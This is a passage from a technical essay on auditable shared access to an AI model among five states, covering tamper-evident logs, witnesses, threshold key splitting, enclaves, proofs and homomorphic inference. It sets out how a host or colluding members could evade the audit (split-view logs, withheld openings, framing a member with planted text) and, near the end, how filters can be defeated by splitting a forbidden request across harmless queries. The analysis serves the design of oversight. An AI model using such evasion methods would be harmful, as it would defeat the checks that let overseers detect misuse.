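A *consistency proof* shows that E has only added entries since A last looked. When the log had six entries, A recorded its root, 39. E now sends 15, 42 and 95. A hashes 15 and 42 to get 39, the old root. It then hashes 42 and 95 to get 91, and 15 and 91 to get 82, the new root. The new log therefore begins with the old one. If E had altered the third entry, the first four would give 36 instead of 15, and A would get 2 instead of 39. With a real hash, E cannot find other codes that match both the old root and the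 new one.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the same tree for public logs of website certificates. It marks entries and pairs differently before hashing them, so nobody can pass off the code of a pair as the code of an entry. It also gives an upper limit for consistency proofs. For a year of the members' traffic, an inclusion proof has at most 21 hashes (672 bytes) and a consistency proof at most 22 (704 bytes). Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, so a day of the members' queries would take about three seconds.

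### What an entry contains

The log has to be useful to the auditor without revealing to the other members what A asked, so most of each entry consists of commitments and hashes.

| Part of the entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Member's name, or an anonymous token | Counting queries against the quota |
| Commitment to the query | A cannot later claim to have asked something else |
| Commitment to the answer | Neither A nor E can later substitute another answer |
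| Hashes of the model and the test program | Showing which versions were in use |
| Result of the rule check and the hash of its proof | Showing that the check ran |
| Encrypted copy of query and answer (optional) | Opening the entry without A's help |

Without the encrypted copy, an entry takes a few hundred bytes and a year's log fits into 1 GB. The copy adds about 10 KB per query, or 18 GB a year. With FlashProve, the members would produce at least 94 GB of inference proofs a day, so it makes more sense to log only the proofs' hashes and delete the files once every member has checked them.

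The machine that answers a query can also sign the query and answer as a pair. *VERIROUTER* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such signatures against dishonest routing services, which pass customers' queries on to AI companies and could alter the answers on the way back. Signing takes 3.84 milliseconds on average. The paper assumes that the AI company is honest and does not collude with the router. Among the five members, E's machine does the signing, so if E extracted the machine's key, E could sign queries and answers that never occurred.

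### Two logs that both pass every test

Suppose E wants to let its ally C exceed the quota. After the sixth entry, E creates a *split view*. It shows A, B and D a log with root 82 that omits C's extra queries, and keeps a second log for C, with root 12, that includes them. Both logs begin with the same six entries, so E can produce a valid consistency proof from 39 to either root.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log operator can show different users different versions of the log, but they leave the remedy outside their standard, so users have to trust each log. Crosby and Wallach require everyone who adds an entry to send the new root to the auditors immediately, and the auditors to compare the roots they receive. E signs every root, so two different signed roots for logs of the same length prove fraud. This works if at least one honest auditor receives the roots, but C will not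 pass on the root that incriminates it.

A stronger remedy is to treat a root as valid only after independent *witnesses* have signed it. Each member runs one witness, a small program that stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only if E supplies a consistency proof from the old root. The witnesses receive only hashes.

If a root needs signatures from *k* of the five witnesses, two conflicting roots need 2*k* signatures, so at least 2*k* − 5 witnesses must have signed both. With three signatures required, one witness signing both roots is enough, and that can be E's own witness. With four required, at least three witnesses must sign both, so E needs two accomplices, but any two members can stop the log by withholding their signatures.

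### How Google found false certificates in public logs

Many companies can issue the certificate behind a browser's padlock for any website, so a single careless or compromised issuer endangers every site. In 2011, an intruder broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created a certificate for Google's websites. Someone used it to intercept the connections of users in Iran for weeks before one of them reported a browser warning. Engineers at Google, including Ben Laurie, then proposed Certificate Transparency, a system in which issuers enter every certificate in public, tamper-evident logs.

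In September 2015, Google used these logs to find a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. It came from Thawte, an issuer owned by the American company Symantec. Symantec said its staff had created the certificate for a test, and it dismissed the people responsible. After further searches, Symantec eventually reported more than 2,000 such test certificates, most for unregistered addresses. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued, and in 2018 Google's browser, Chrome, stopped accepting certificates from Symantec's old system.

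The logs did not prevent the false certificate, but they made it visible to a company that knew which certificates it had ordered. The five members can likewise check the entries under their own names. If A finds 1,050 entries for a day on which it sent 900 queries, someone else has used its quota. However, Google could also read the entries, whereas the other members cannot tell from a commitment by D whether it hides a question about fishing or one about a nerve agent.

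### No log entry, no answer

A log proves that E has not changed an entry since adding it, but not that E added every query. Certificate Transparency addresses this problem by having the log return a signed receipt when an issuer submits a certificate. Browsers can then refuse certificates that come without a receipt. Chrome began requiring receipts for one class of certificates in January 2015, which is why Thawte's test certificate was in a log.

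The refusal protects a browser's user from a false certificate. In the coalition, a member that asks a forbidden question wants the answer, so its own software cannot be relied on to refuse, and the machine that runs the model has to do so instead.

1. A's client sends E the encrypted query and a commitment to it.
2. E adds the commitment to the log and calculates the new root.
3. The witnesses check that the new log extends the old one and sign the root.
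4. The enclave checks the signatures and the inclusion proof, decrypts the query, and compares it with the commitment. If anything does not match, it stops.
5. The model answers. The enclave has a commitment to the answer logged in the same way and then sends the answer to A.

If a round trip to the witnesses takes 70 milliseconds, the two log entries would add about 0.14 seconds to each query. Writing two entries per query instead of one doubles the length of the log but adds only one hash to an inclusion proof.

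The enclave should require the finished log entry before the model answers, because a receipt in Certificate Transparency is only a promise to add the entry within a fixed time. If E broke that promise after the model had answered, someone would have to present the receipt to expose it, and a member who asked a forbidden question has no reason to do that. E could also restart the enclave and reuse an old log entry. If the model's random numbers are derived from the entry, the model will give more or less the same answer again, so A gains nothing.

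The guarantee depends on who can run the model. Under MPC, every computer that holds a share can require the log entry before it takes part, so an unlogged answer is possible only if all the necessary computers skip this check. In an enclave, the guarantee holds until E breaks the chip and copies the weights. In the usual homomorphic systems, E can read the weights, so it can query the model on its own without creating a log entry.

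### Sealed court orders on a public ledger

Courts have a similar problem with secret surveillance. In the United States, investigators can obtain users' data from technology companies with a court order that a judge keeps sealed. Google received 27,850 such requests in 2016. Judges often forget to unseal the orders, and the public can hardly tell whether the agencies follow the rules. Also in 2016, a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested on suspicion of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

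*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that makes such conduct detectable while keeping the orders secret. Everyone involved posts to a public ledger, and nobody can remove anything from it.

1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order.
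3. The company checks the judge's signature and compares the request with the agency's commitment on the ledger. Only then does it hand over the data, and it posts a commitment to what it delivered, with a proof that this matches the order.
4. Anyone can check the proofs. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the commitment.

The judges can also calculate statistics together without revealing individual cases. Each judge takes a number, such as how many orders they issued against Google, and splits it into shares, one for each of the twelve federal appeals courts. The courts then use MPC to add up the judges' numbers. In the tests, this took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. The five members could calculate their total number of alarms the same way.

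In the third step, the company does what the enclave does in the members' scheme, and the forged orders would have failed there. But Frankle and colleagues stress that no technology alone can ensure that a log matches what happened. Their system relies partly on the agency and the company each reporting the other's omissions. If the two collude, they can post nothing or post consistent lies. The last safeguard is then the trial, where a judge can ask for the ledger entries before admitting the evidence. A coalition lacks this safeguard, because a member that gets an unlogged answer from E never has to present it to anybody.

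### What a closed log reveals

Even if nobody opens an entry, the log shows when each member asked and how often. Frankle and colleagues give the example of a district with little crime, where just learning that a judge has approved surveillance could alert a criminal organisation. In the coalition, A normally sends about 40 queries an hour. If it sends 300 in the hour after an incident at sea, the other members can guess the subject.

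The commitments are all 32 bytes long, but the sizes of the encrypted query and the encrypted copy, and the time the model takes, also reveal information because they depend on the length of the text. An observer who sees a 60-page attachment sent just before a summit could infer that it is probably the draft treaty. If E's machine sends the answer token by token, the size of each packet also reveals the length of each token. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed in 2024 that these lengths were enough to reconstruct part of the encrypted answers of commercial AI assistants.

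The usual remedy is *padding*, which fills every message up to a standard size. If the members allow three sizes, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, an observer learns only which of the three A used. The extra traffic is negligible, but to hide the running time the model must process the filler as well.

Hiding the timing takes more GPU time and adds delay. Each member would send one query every 86.4 seconds, using dummy queries to fill the gaps. Everyone would then send 1,000 queries a day, so the quota would need no separate check. But 20 urgent questions would take 29 minutes to send, and every dummy would use as much GPU time as a real query. Members could instead each send a batch of 42 queries every hour, so a ministry could send its 20 questions together after waiting half an hour on average.

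Leaving out names gives limited anonymity when there are only five members. Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges use *group signatures*, which show that some judge in a large group signed without revealing which one. There are about 900 federal judges, but with only five members, a query sent when it is three in the morning in four of their capitals probably came from the fifth. Anonymous members must also make sure that E does not give each of them a different root, because E could then recognise a member by the root it presents later. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues limit how often a log may sign a new root.

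### A key in five pieces

Only the member that made a commitment can open it. If A refuses to reveal its random number, or claims to have lost it, nobody else can read the query. The encrypted copy in the log makes the query readable without A's cooperation, provided that no single member holds the decryption key.

A encrypts the text of each query with a fresh key, then encrypts that key so that the members can recover it together. Suppose the fresh key is 9 and the joint secret is 7. The matching public key is the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23, which is 13. A picks a random number, 3, and logs 2³ = 8 and the remainder when 9 × 13³ is divided by 23, which is 16.

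The five members share the secret, 7, by Shamir's method. Each holds one point on the curve 7 + 6*x* + 3*x*², whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret. A holds the value at 1, B the value at 2, and so on, which gives 5, 9, 8, 2 and 2 modulo 11. Any three members can combine their points to recover the curve and the secret. Two members learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a curve that fits their two points. The members can choose the curve jointly, so that nobody ever knows the 7.

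To open A's entry, B, C and D each raise the logged 8 to the power of their own piece and keep the remainder after division by 23. They get 9, 4 and 18. The auditor combines these as 9⁶ × 4³ × 18³, using exponents that depend only on which three members take part, and gets a remainder of 12. The fresh key multiplied by 12 must leave a remainder of 16, so the key is 9, since 9 × 12 = 108 leaves 16. The members never bring their pieces together, and the auditor can decrypt only this one entry. If B, C and D send their results only to the auditor, they approve the opening without reading A's query themselves. Each also proves in zero knowledge that it used its real piece, because one false result would make the text unreadable.

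The threshold decides who can block an opening and who can abuse the key.

| | Any 3 of 5 | Any 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Members who together can open everything | 3 | 4 |
| Members who together can block every opening | 3 | 2 |
| Votes needed to open A's query against its will | 3 of the other 4 | all of the other 4 |
| Pieces the members can afford to lose | 2 | 1 |

As with shares of the model, a threshold of three lets the other three parties open the logs without A's or B's consent. A threshold of four prevents this, but it also lets A and B block any investigation of each other.

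Whether the accused member has a vote makes little difference. If the threshold is three, A cannot stop three others who agree, and if it is four, the other four must be unanimous whether or not A votes. The members could improve on both options by giving two more pieces to neutral outsiders, such as judges from non-participating states, and requiring five of the seven. A bloc of three would then need both outsiders to abuse the key, and an accused member with one ally could no longer block an opening.

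### Logging one question and asking another

Like the commitment in commit-and-prove, the encrypted copy is useful only if it matches the query the model answers. An enclave that receives the query can check this easily. A sends the enclave its random number, 3, along with the query, and the enclave repeats the encryption. The model answers only if the enclave gets 8 and 16 and the fresh key decrypts the logged copy to the same text.

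Without an enclave, A has to prove the match in zero knowledge. Frankle and colleagues built a proof that two commitments hide the same text, which agencies in their system need to show that a request names the same account as the judge's order. The proof is 287 bytes long and takes a few milliseconds to check. In their tests on texts of up to 1,232 bytes, making a proof took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes. A 2,000-token query is about seven times as long as the longest of those texts. The proof system needs secret numbers during setup. They suggest that several institutions generate these jointly by MPC, which is safe if at least one of them is honest, so each of the five members can protect itself by taking part.

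An agency can also prove that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders without revealing which one. Checking this proof took 338 milliseconds.

### An opening that leaves a trace

If three members secretly combine their pieces of the key, the log does not record it, because every member has a copy of the logged ciphertexts and the three can decrypt them on their own computers. The log also would not reveal a thief who used three stolen pieces.

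*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) examines this problem for encrypted messages, which many governments want to be able to read with a warrant. The paper notes that a stolen signing key is easier to detect than a stolen decryption key, because the thief has to show the forgeries to somebody. In *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, Kaptchuk argues that the master key should be mathematically unusable unless the audit trail exists.

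Green and colleagues can achieve this for future messages. Before any surveillance begins, the investigators must get a judge to approve a warrant and then post an activation notice on a public ledger. The notice includes a proof that the warrant respects general limits, such as a cap on the number of targets, and any information the rules require them to make public. Every sender's software reads the latest notice and encrypts each message twice, once for the recipient and once for the investigators. The investigators can open the second copy only if a warrant covering the message was already active when it was sent. Otherwise the copy reveals nothing about the message, even if someone later steals all their keys.

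Opening messages sent before the warrant was issued is much harder. The sender would have to encrypt each message so that it can be decrypted with a proof that somebody has published a matching warrant, even though that warrant does not exist yet. This could be done with *extractable witness encryption*, but cryptographers think that a general form of it is unlikely to exist. Green and colleagues proved that any system of this kind implies a form of extractable witness encryption. They conclude that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse and do not recommend deploying either version.

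Their first system would suit the coalition if the members were suspicious of what one of them would ask in the future. After a run of alarms, they could activate a warrant for D's queries over the next 30 days. All of D's earlier queries would stay closed, even the one that set off the first alarm.

For past queries, the members have to use a weaker rule. Each member's key software gives its partial result only if it receives an inclusion proof, under a root with enough witness signatures, that somebody has logged a request to open that entry. Honest members then never help open an entry secretly. But three dishonest members could change their software, so the rule protects the archive only as well as the threshold does.

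### The price of an archive that can be opened

Anyone who later controls enough key pieces can open the archive. If three members fall out with A after four years, they can read 1.46 million of its queries, and so can a thief who steals three pieces. If each piece had a 5 per cent chance of being stolen, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least three would be about 0.12 per cent, and of losing at least four 0.003 per cent. The risk is higher if all five ministries run the same key software, because a single flaw would then expose all the pieces.

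Thieves can also collect pieces one at a time over several years. To prevent this, the members can refresh their pieces. They split 0 by the same method, so that B gets 8, C gets 4 and D gets 2, and each adds the new number to its old piece. B now has 6, C has 1 and D has 4. Combined in the same proportions as before, the new pieces still give 6×6 + 3×1 + 3×4 = 51, which is 7 in the circle of 11. But a thief who combines B's old 9 with the new pieces of C and D gets 69, which is 3 instead of 7.

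Refreshing does not protect against three members who turn hostile together, so the members must destroy the key. They could create a new joint key every month and delete the pieces of each old one after a fixed period. Nobody can prove that he has deleted his piece, but the scheme works even if some members keep theirs. If opening takes three of five pieces, three deletions make the archive permanently unreadable, since only two pieces remain. If it takes four, two deletions are enough, which is another argument for the higher threshold.

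Deleting the log entries themselves is less useful, since every member may have copies, but it does save storage. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, E can remove old entries and prove that it removed only those the members had agreed to delete, without weakening the remaining log.

Others have tried to make data expire without relying on key holders. *Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2009) was designed to protect old emails archived by providers from theft and legal seizure. It scattered the pieces of each key over a large file-sharing network whose computers delete data after some hours. Within a year, another group showed that an attacker could join the network with many fake computers and collect nearly all the pieces before they disappeared. The pieces would probably be safer with five states that know one another and sign a treaty.

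The ciphertexts also carry the risk that someone may one day find a fast way to break the encryption. Commitments can avoid this risk. A's earlier commitment, made from powers of 2 and 3, was 4, for the query 3 and the random number 4. The query 5 with the random number 1 also gives 4, and so does every other possible query with the right random number. Even someone with unlimited computing power therefore can't tell which query A used. Frankle and colleagues recommend such *perfectly hiding* commitments where a later leak would be catastrophic, as in national security. The encrypted copy can't be perfectly hiding, because the public key 13 determines the secret key 7.

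A log that contains only commitments would therefore protect A's past queries better than any threshold. The members could still demand that A open an entry, and could suspend A if it refused. That threat is sufficient for a suspected breach of the quota or the clearance rule. It is less convincing if the members fear that D has learned how to make a pathogen, because D may accept suspension and the members would still not know what D had asked.

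If the members keep encrypted copies, they have to hold the keys for longer than it takes to notice a problem. It takes about 100 days of counting alarms to notice a member that sends one forbidden query a day. If the members deleted their keys after 30 days, the auditor could read only the last 30 days of that member's queries. Keeping the keys for 120 days would let him read them all, but the archive would then always hold about 600,000 queries that three or four members could open.

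## One combined design, its cost and whom it still trusts

Each tool covers only part of what the members want, so they have to chain several together. Suppose A's defence ministry again asks where an intruder could enter its network. The members could handle the query with enclaves throughout, enclaves plus cryptographic proofs, or cryptography alone. Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice*, a survey of ways to hide prompts and answers from a cloud provider, expect the technology to develop in a similar order. They think enclaves can serve large models today, and that adding cryptography can then reduce the trust placed in hardware, though this takes more computing. They see homomorphic encryption as the long-term goal.

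The survey covers only whether anyone but the user can read the text. The members also want to check the host and one another, so the middle version here uses cryptography mainly for that.

### One query in seven steps

In the simplest version, only A's own computers and the enclaves at E handle readable text. The members have split the weight key into five pieces, and a machine needs four of them to load the model. A log root needs four of the five witnesses. The key for opening log entries is split into seven pieces, two of them held by judges from outside the coalition, and opening an entry takes five. Queries carry the member's name because the auditor has to count alarms for each member.

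| Step | Tool | Who learns something |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Credential | Zero-knowledge proof of a clearance certificate | E learns that a cleared person at A is asking |
| 2. Commitment and first log entry | Commitment signed by A, encrypted copy, log, witnesses | All members learn when A asked and the padded size of the query |
| 3. Rule check | Classifier in the enclave | Nobody yet |
| 4. Private computation | Model in the enclave | E learns how long the model ran |
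| 5. Check of the answer | Attestation, which A verified before sending the query | A learns that a chip with a genuine key vouches for the agreed program |
| 6. Second log entry | Verdict of the rule check, commitment to the answer | All members learn whether the query passed, and A gets the answer |
| 7. Possible opening | Threshold decryption | The auditor reads this query and its answer |

A signs its commitments with a key that never leaves the ministry. Without this signature, E could add entries in A's name and later accuse A of making those queries. The classifier reads the answer as well as the query, because a harmless-looking question can produce a forbidden answer.

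An ordinary model that writes 140 words a second needs 2.7 seconds for a 500-token answer. Phala measured a slowdown of up to 7 per cent for most queries, which adds at most 0.2 seconds here. Hazy Research measured less than 1 per cent for Qwen-32B, an open model, with about 8,000 tokens of input. The two log entries add 0.14 seconds. Attestation adds less than 0.1 seconds according to *LLM-Redactor* (2026), which tested the client's side of the exchange but ran no model in the enclave. If the classifier takes another second, A waits about a second and a half longer than usual. A also can't read the answer as the model writes it, because the enclave must check and log all of it first.

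The members need eight H100s for a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick. They need at least 13 for a model with a trillion parameters, and its speed in enclaves is harder to predict.

### Adding proofs

In the second version, E's enclave also makes two proofs for each query. The first shows A that the agreed weights produced the answer, and only A can check it because the check requires the query. The second shows all members that the agreed classifier gave the logged verdict on the committed text, without revealing the text.

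A doesn't have to wait for either proof, because the host returns the answer at once and delivers both proofs later. South calls this "predict, then prove". The enclave still decides immediately whether a query passes. If E has broken the enclave and faked a verdict, the missing or invalid proof exposes this, but by then the model may already have given a forbidden answer.

At FlashProve's speed, the proof for A takes about 23 seconds on one H100. The second proof, for a classifier with 31 billion parameters, takes about 47 seconds at the speed Attestable reports. Generating both proofs for the members' 5,000 daily queries would occupy about four H100s around the clock. Six would leave room for busy hours, making 14 in total with the eight that run the model. These estimates assume that provers run as fast inside an enclave with the query hidden as they did in the published tests.

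Checking the proof of a 2,500-token exchange would take A about 51 seconds on one processor thread, if the time grows in proportion to the length of the text. A would therefore know a little over a minute after receiving the answer whether the agreed model wrote it, and the ministry should not reconfigure its network before then.

Test tokens hidden in the query would add much less overhead than proofs, and Pal and colleagues propose them as extra protection against faked attestations. But they fail in the main case where A needs the proof, which is when E has a stolen signing key and can read the test tokens along with the query.

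### The same query with cryptography alone

Without enclaves, A must do more of the work itself. Its official proves her clearance as before. The ministry's own H100 then takes about 38 seconds to prove that the committed query passes the classifier. A encrypts the query under a homomorphic key that only A holds, and proves that the ciphertext contains the committed text. E computes on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted answer. A checks the answer with test tokens, which Pal and colleagues consider suitable for homomorphic encryption.

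At the speed TurboFHE reports, reading 2,000 tokens takes about 25 minutes on one H100. Writing 500 tokens takes about three more minutes at Bel-0's speed. The total of about half an hour is only a rough estimate because it combines speeds from two different systems. To handle all 5,000 daily queries, the members would need the 86 H100s and eleven copies of Bel-0 estimated earlier, plus one H100 in each member's capital for the rule check.

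This gives access to a model with 8 billion parameters. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) found no larger model among 20 systems using the CKKS scheme. They estimate that models take roughly 10,000 times as long to run under encryption. Only a fifth of the implementations they surveyed run a standard model unchanged and keep the whole prompt encrypted. If the members chose one of the others, they would have to agree on the altered model and test it again.

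A model of this size also fits on a single GPU. If its weights are public, A can run it on its own hardware in complete secrecy, without a host. Cryptography alone will be worth its overhead to the members only when it can run models that they can't each run on their own.

This version also changes the rule check. A proves that its question passes, but E returns the answer encrypted, so A reads the answer before anyone can check it. Since A never submits a question that fails, the auditor has no alarms to count, and an opening would need some other reason for suspicion.

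MPC would preserve joint control over the weights, but it would be slower. Pal and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on two computers with 131 input tokens. The first token took 22 seconds and 100 tokens took 38 minutes, so a 500-token answer would take about three hours. Their times are nearly the same on a local network and a long-distance line, which suggests that the times exclude sending the single-use keys. Even for the much smaller BERT-Base, sending these keys would take over seven minutes on their long-distance line.

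Under MPC, a computer could also leave some tokens out of the calculation and still pass the test-token check. To prevent this, Pal and colleagues add one of 100 disturbances to the numbers that represent each token, and a small trained program identifies the disturbance from the result. The program is right about 99 per cent of the time at each position, but the user accepts the answer only if every position matches. If the errors were independent, an honest host would pass only 28 per cent of the time with a 128-token query, and practically never with 2,000 tokens. The members would have to tolerate some mismatches, which would let a dishonest computer leave out a few tokens.

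| | Enclaves | Enclaves with proofs | Cryptography alone (homomorphic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wait for an answer | 1.5 s (estimate) | 1.5 s, proof about a minute later (estimate) | about 30 minutes (estimate) |
| Hardware for 5,000 queries a day | 8 H100s | 14 H100s (estimate) | over 90 H100s and 11 copies of Bel-0 (estimate) |
| Largest model today | about a trillion parameters (estimate) | 400 billion | 8 billion |
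| A's secrecy depends on | chip maker, E's building, enclave software | the same | encryption and A's own computer |
| Correct answers depend on | the same as secrecy | sound proof system and verifier | test tokens |
| Who can copy the weights | E, if it breaks a chip | E, if it breaks a chip | E, at any time |

For five states that want to share a strong model now, the second version is the best choice, because six more GPUs stop E from altering answers unnoticed. The extra GPUs don't improve secrecy, which still depends on the chips, the guards and the site.

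Prem AI's *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* likewise describes enclaves as the only method that runs full-size models with acceptable delay. Prem AI develops private AI systems and employs two co-authors of the survey by Andreoletti and colleagues, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The figures above nevertheless support it.

### How much of the chain anyone has built

South comes closest to a complete chain. In his main example, an employee gives an AI agent limited authority, using a credential that proves the employee's status without revealing more. The agent searches confidential documents through an enclave or MPC, and each component signs a short record of what it did. South proposes this chain but has tested only individual links.

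One of these parts is private document search. Several servers hold shares of both the search query and the documents, and they compare the two under MPC. They then fetch the best matches by private retrieval, so no server learns which documents it returned. Finding the best match among 100,000 records took up to 10 seconds and succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time. All the servers ran as processes on one processor, so these times don't include long-distance communication. The protocol also assumes that every server follows the rules, that most of them do not collude, and that a trusted dealer hands out random numbers. The last assumption would be the hardest for the five members to satisfy.

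The other tested part combines a test result with a commitment to the model. The developer proves how a model with a given hash performs on a set of test questions. Anyone who later doubts an answer can demand a proof that the model with the same hash wrote it. The members could use this to check that E runs the model they tested for safety. In South's experiments, proving one pass through a 250,000-parameter language model took 46 minutes and needed a 219 GB proving key. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove a 400-billion-parameter model's run on 1,000 test questions, at 2,500 tokens each including the answer, in just over six hours.

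South also describes, but does not test, an enclave for a community's shared data, where administrators could delete or extract records only if several representatives sign. The second version relies on proofs about computations inside enclaves or MPC, which South only suggests.

Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK*, rated five families of methods on speed, usefulness and fit with the likely attackers, and found that none meets more than two of the three criteria. No enclave system he surveyed addresses *side channels*, such as timing and memory traffic, that can leak secrets from the chip. He also found no design that keeps the whole path from query to answer confidential when the system fetches documents. If A wants the model to consult the shared archive, the search has to run inside the same enclave as the model, because E could otherwise learn the subject of the query from the documents the enclave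 requests.

### Who could cheat together

The table assumes the thresholds above and a sound computer at A. In the rows for member coalitions, the partners are C and D. "Enclaves" means the first version, "proofs" the second and "cryptography" the homomorphic version.

| Coalition | Read A's queries | Alter A's answers unnoticed | Hide a violation | Frame A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E alone | Enclaves and proofs: after breaking a chip. Cryptography: no | Enclaves: after breaking a chip. Proofs: no. Cryptography: probably not | Enclaves and proofs: after breaking a chip. Cryptography: yes | Enclaves: a false alarm, after breaking a chip. Others: no |
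| E and the chip maker | Enclaves and proofs: yes. Cryptography: no | Enclaves: yes. Proofs: no. Cryptography: probably not | All versions: yes | Enclaves: a false alarm. Others: no |
| E and C | As E alone | As E alone | As E alone, and C can share E's copy of the model | As E alone |
| E, C and D | As E alone, plus the logged copies if both judges help | As E alone | All versions: yes | As E alone |

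The chip maker is E's most useful partner because it can certify a false key without anyone touching a machine the other members are guarding. Another member, such as C, would help E little, because together they hold only two pieces of any key. C would help more under MPC if E and C ran the two computers.

The proofs address the second column but not the third. If E runs a copied model on a computer without a log, nobody will notice the lack of a proof, because nobody expects one.

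E, C and D can hide a violation without breaking any of the cryptography. If all three refuse to open an entry, it stays closed, because the other two members and the judges hold only four of the five pieces needed. The three also control enough witnesses to show A and B different logs. D could then put 1,000 queries a day into the log that A sees and another 1,000 into B's. A and B would discover this if they compared roots directly, which takes one short message a day.

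If an alarm is false, A can prove in zero knowledge that its committed text scores below the threshold, because it has the random number used in the commitment. This clears A without revealing the query. It doesn't help if the classifier does flag an innocent query, which another member can cause deliberately. For example, E's embassy could send A's ministry a letter with a paragraph on nerve agents, and the classifier would flag the query when A asked the AI to translate it. A could then clear itself only by opening the entry or handing over the letter.

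### Where secrecy and checking conflict

Hiding the query makes the answer easier to check. If E can't read queries, it can't single out the one about A's network and falsify the answer. It can only alter the model for every query, which the test tokens are good at detecting. Pal and colleagues found that private computation with a built-in check took 22 seconds for one token, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier proof system. FlashProve has since made proofs fast enough to remove this speed advantage, but hiding the query still prevents E from falsifying only selected answers.

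Counting queries and checking clearances don't require access to the text either. Hiding when each member asks requires dummy queries, but these need no extra GPUs because the estimates above already assume every member uses its full quota.

Keeping queries private conflicts with enforcing a ban on forbidden subjects. *FuseFSS* (2026), which presents a faster form of two-server MPC, acknowledges that private computation can hinder monitoring and abuse prevention. It suggests access control, limits on the number of requests, and checks on outputs at the point where the system reveals them. In a company, that point may be a server the company controls. In the coalition's homomorphic version, it is A's own computer, so A would be checking itself. The enclave versions can check the answer before A receives it, an advantage over the mathematically stronger homomorphic design.

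The encrypted copies in the log create the other conflict. Andreoletti and colleagues count a system as private only if nobody but the client can read the prompt and the answer. A log that five of seven key holders can open fails this test in every version, including the one with homomorphic encryption. Without the copies, the members would depend on A to open its own commitments.

In the enclave versions, the members can reduce the conflict by having the enclave log a copy only when the classifier raises an alarm. With 50 false alarms a day and keys kept for 120 days, the archive would contain about 6,000 queries instead of 600,000. But the auditor could not read violations that the classifier missed, or the harmless-looking questions that came before an alarm.

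## What remains unverifiable when every tool works

If nobody colludes, no program has a bug and no chip leaks its key, then every query reaches the agreed model, every proof is valid and the log is complete. The members therefore know exactly which calculations ran on which texts. But their rules also cover purposes, consequences and events on other computers, and the calculations reveal little about those.

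### The same words for two purposes

A's questions about its own network can be identical to an attacker's. If D's intelligence service steals the file that A's ministry sent and submits the same text, a test based only on the text must give both queries the same result. It will therefore be wrong about one of them, however good the classifier is.

Whether a treaty permits an activity often depends on its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets states keep a dangerous germ for protective or other peaceful purposes but not as a weapon. A question about growing anthrax may be worded the same way for either purpose.

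The members can give the test facts that are not in the text. Each could register the addresses of its own networks, and the enclave would then discuss the weak points of a registered network only with its owner. That would stop D as long as the stolen file identifies the network. For biology, a laboratory could attach a signed licence stating the purpose of its research. The enclave can check the signature, but the stated purpose is still a claim by the signer, which for a state's own laboratories is usually a ministry of that state.

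### Rules that no program can decide

For some rules, no test can always determine whether a program complies, even when the program's text contains all the relevant information. Suppose a checker could always tell from a program's text whether the program will ever delete a file. For any program P that deletes nothing, we could write a new program that runs P and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file only if P finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

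Because language models can write programs, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) concluded in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can decide for every output whether its behaviour is acceptable. They concede that the theorem assumes unlimited length and memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers. They add that checking the behaviour of real programs is still hard, as decades of virus detection have shown.

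*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all others exists if and only if some program can determine whether the rule forbids any given text. A program can do this for a list of banned phrases. For a rule that no program can decide, every filter is wrong about infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

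This theorem, too, proves less about the five members' system than it might seem to. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 500-token answers is finite, at 10 to the power of 2,500, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, though nobody could write it. A count of errors also doesn't show how often they occur, because a filter may be wrong only about texts that nobody will ever send. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, a filter exists that blocks everything forbidden and refuses harmless texts as rarely as one likes. It passes the harmless texts in a finite set that covers nearly all of the use, and blocks everything else. For an undecidable rule, however, there is no general method of building such filters.

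A violator does not follow the usual pattern of use. If one query in 10,000 breaks the rule, as assumed earlier, the members receive one such query every two days. If the filter misses 1 per cent of these, a forbidden answer gets out about every 200 days, even if the filter handles every ordinary query correctly.

Exact enforcement is possible when the AI acts instead of only writing. No program can always predict whether another will perform a forbidden action, but a monitor can watch the other program run and stop it just before it does. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor makes no mistakes if someone can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. If the shared AI operated tools from inside the enclave, the enclave could block all its connections to other members' networks. But the enclave could not stop an official who reads the AI's advice from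 making the connection on his own computer.

### Harmless answers that add up to a harmful whole

Glukhov and colleagues explain why splitting a request across several queries can defeat any filter that checks them one at a time. Any text, including a forbidden one, consists of parts that a useful model must be allowed to write. In the extreme case, these parts are single letters.

The argument assumes that the user already knows how the parts fit together and which harmless questions will produce them. Someone who asks for a text letter by letter must already know the text, so they learn nothing. The danger comes from users who know the outline but lack the difficult pieces, and Glukhov and colleagues think its size has to be judged case by case. Keeping a running total of points across queries reduces the danger from combinations that the members have thought of.

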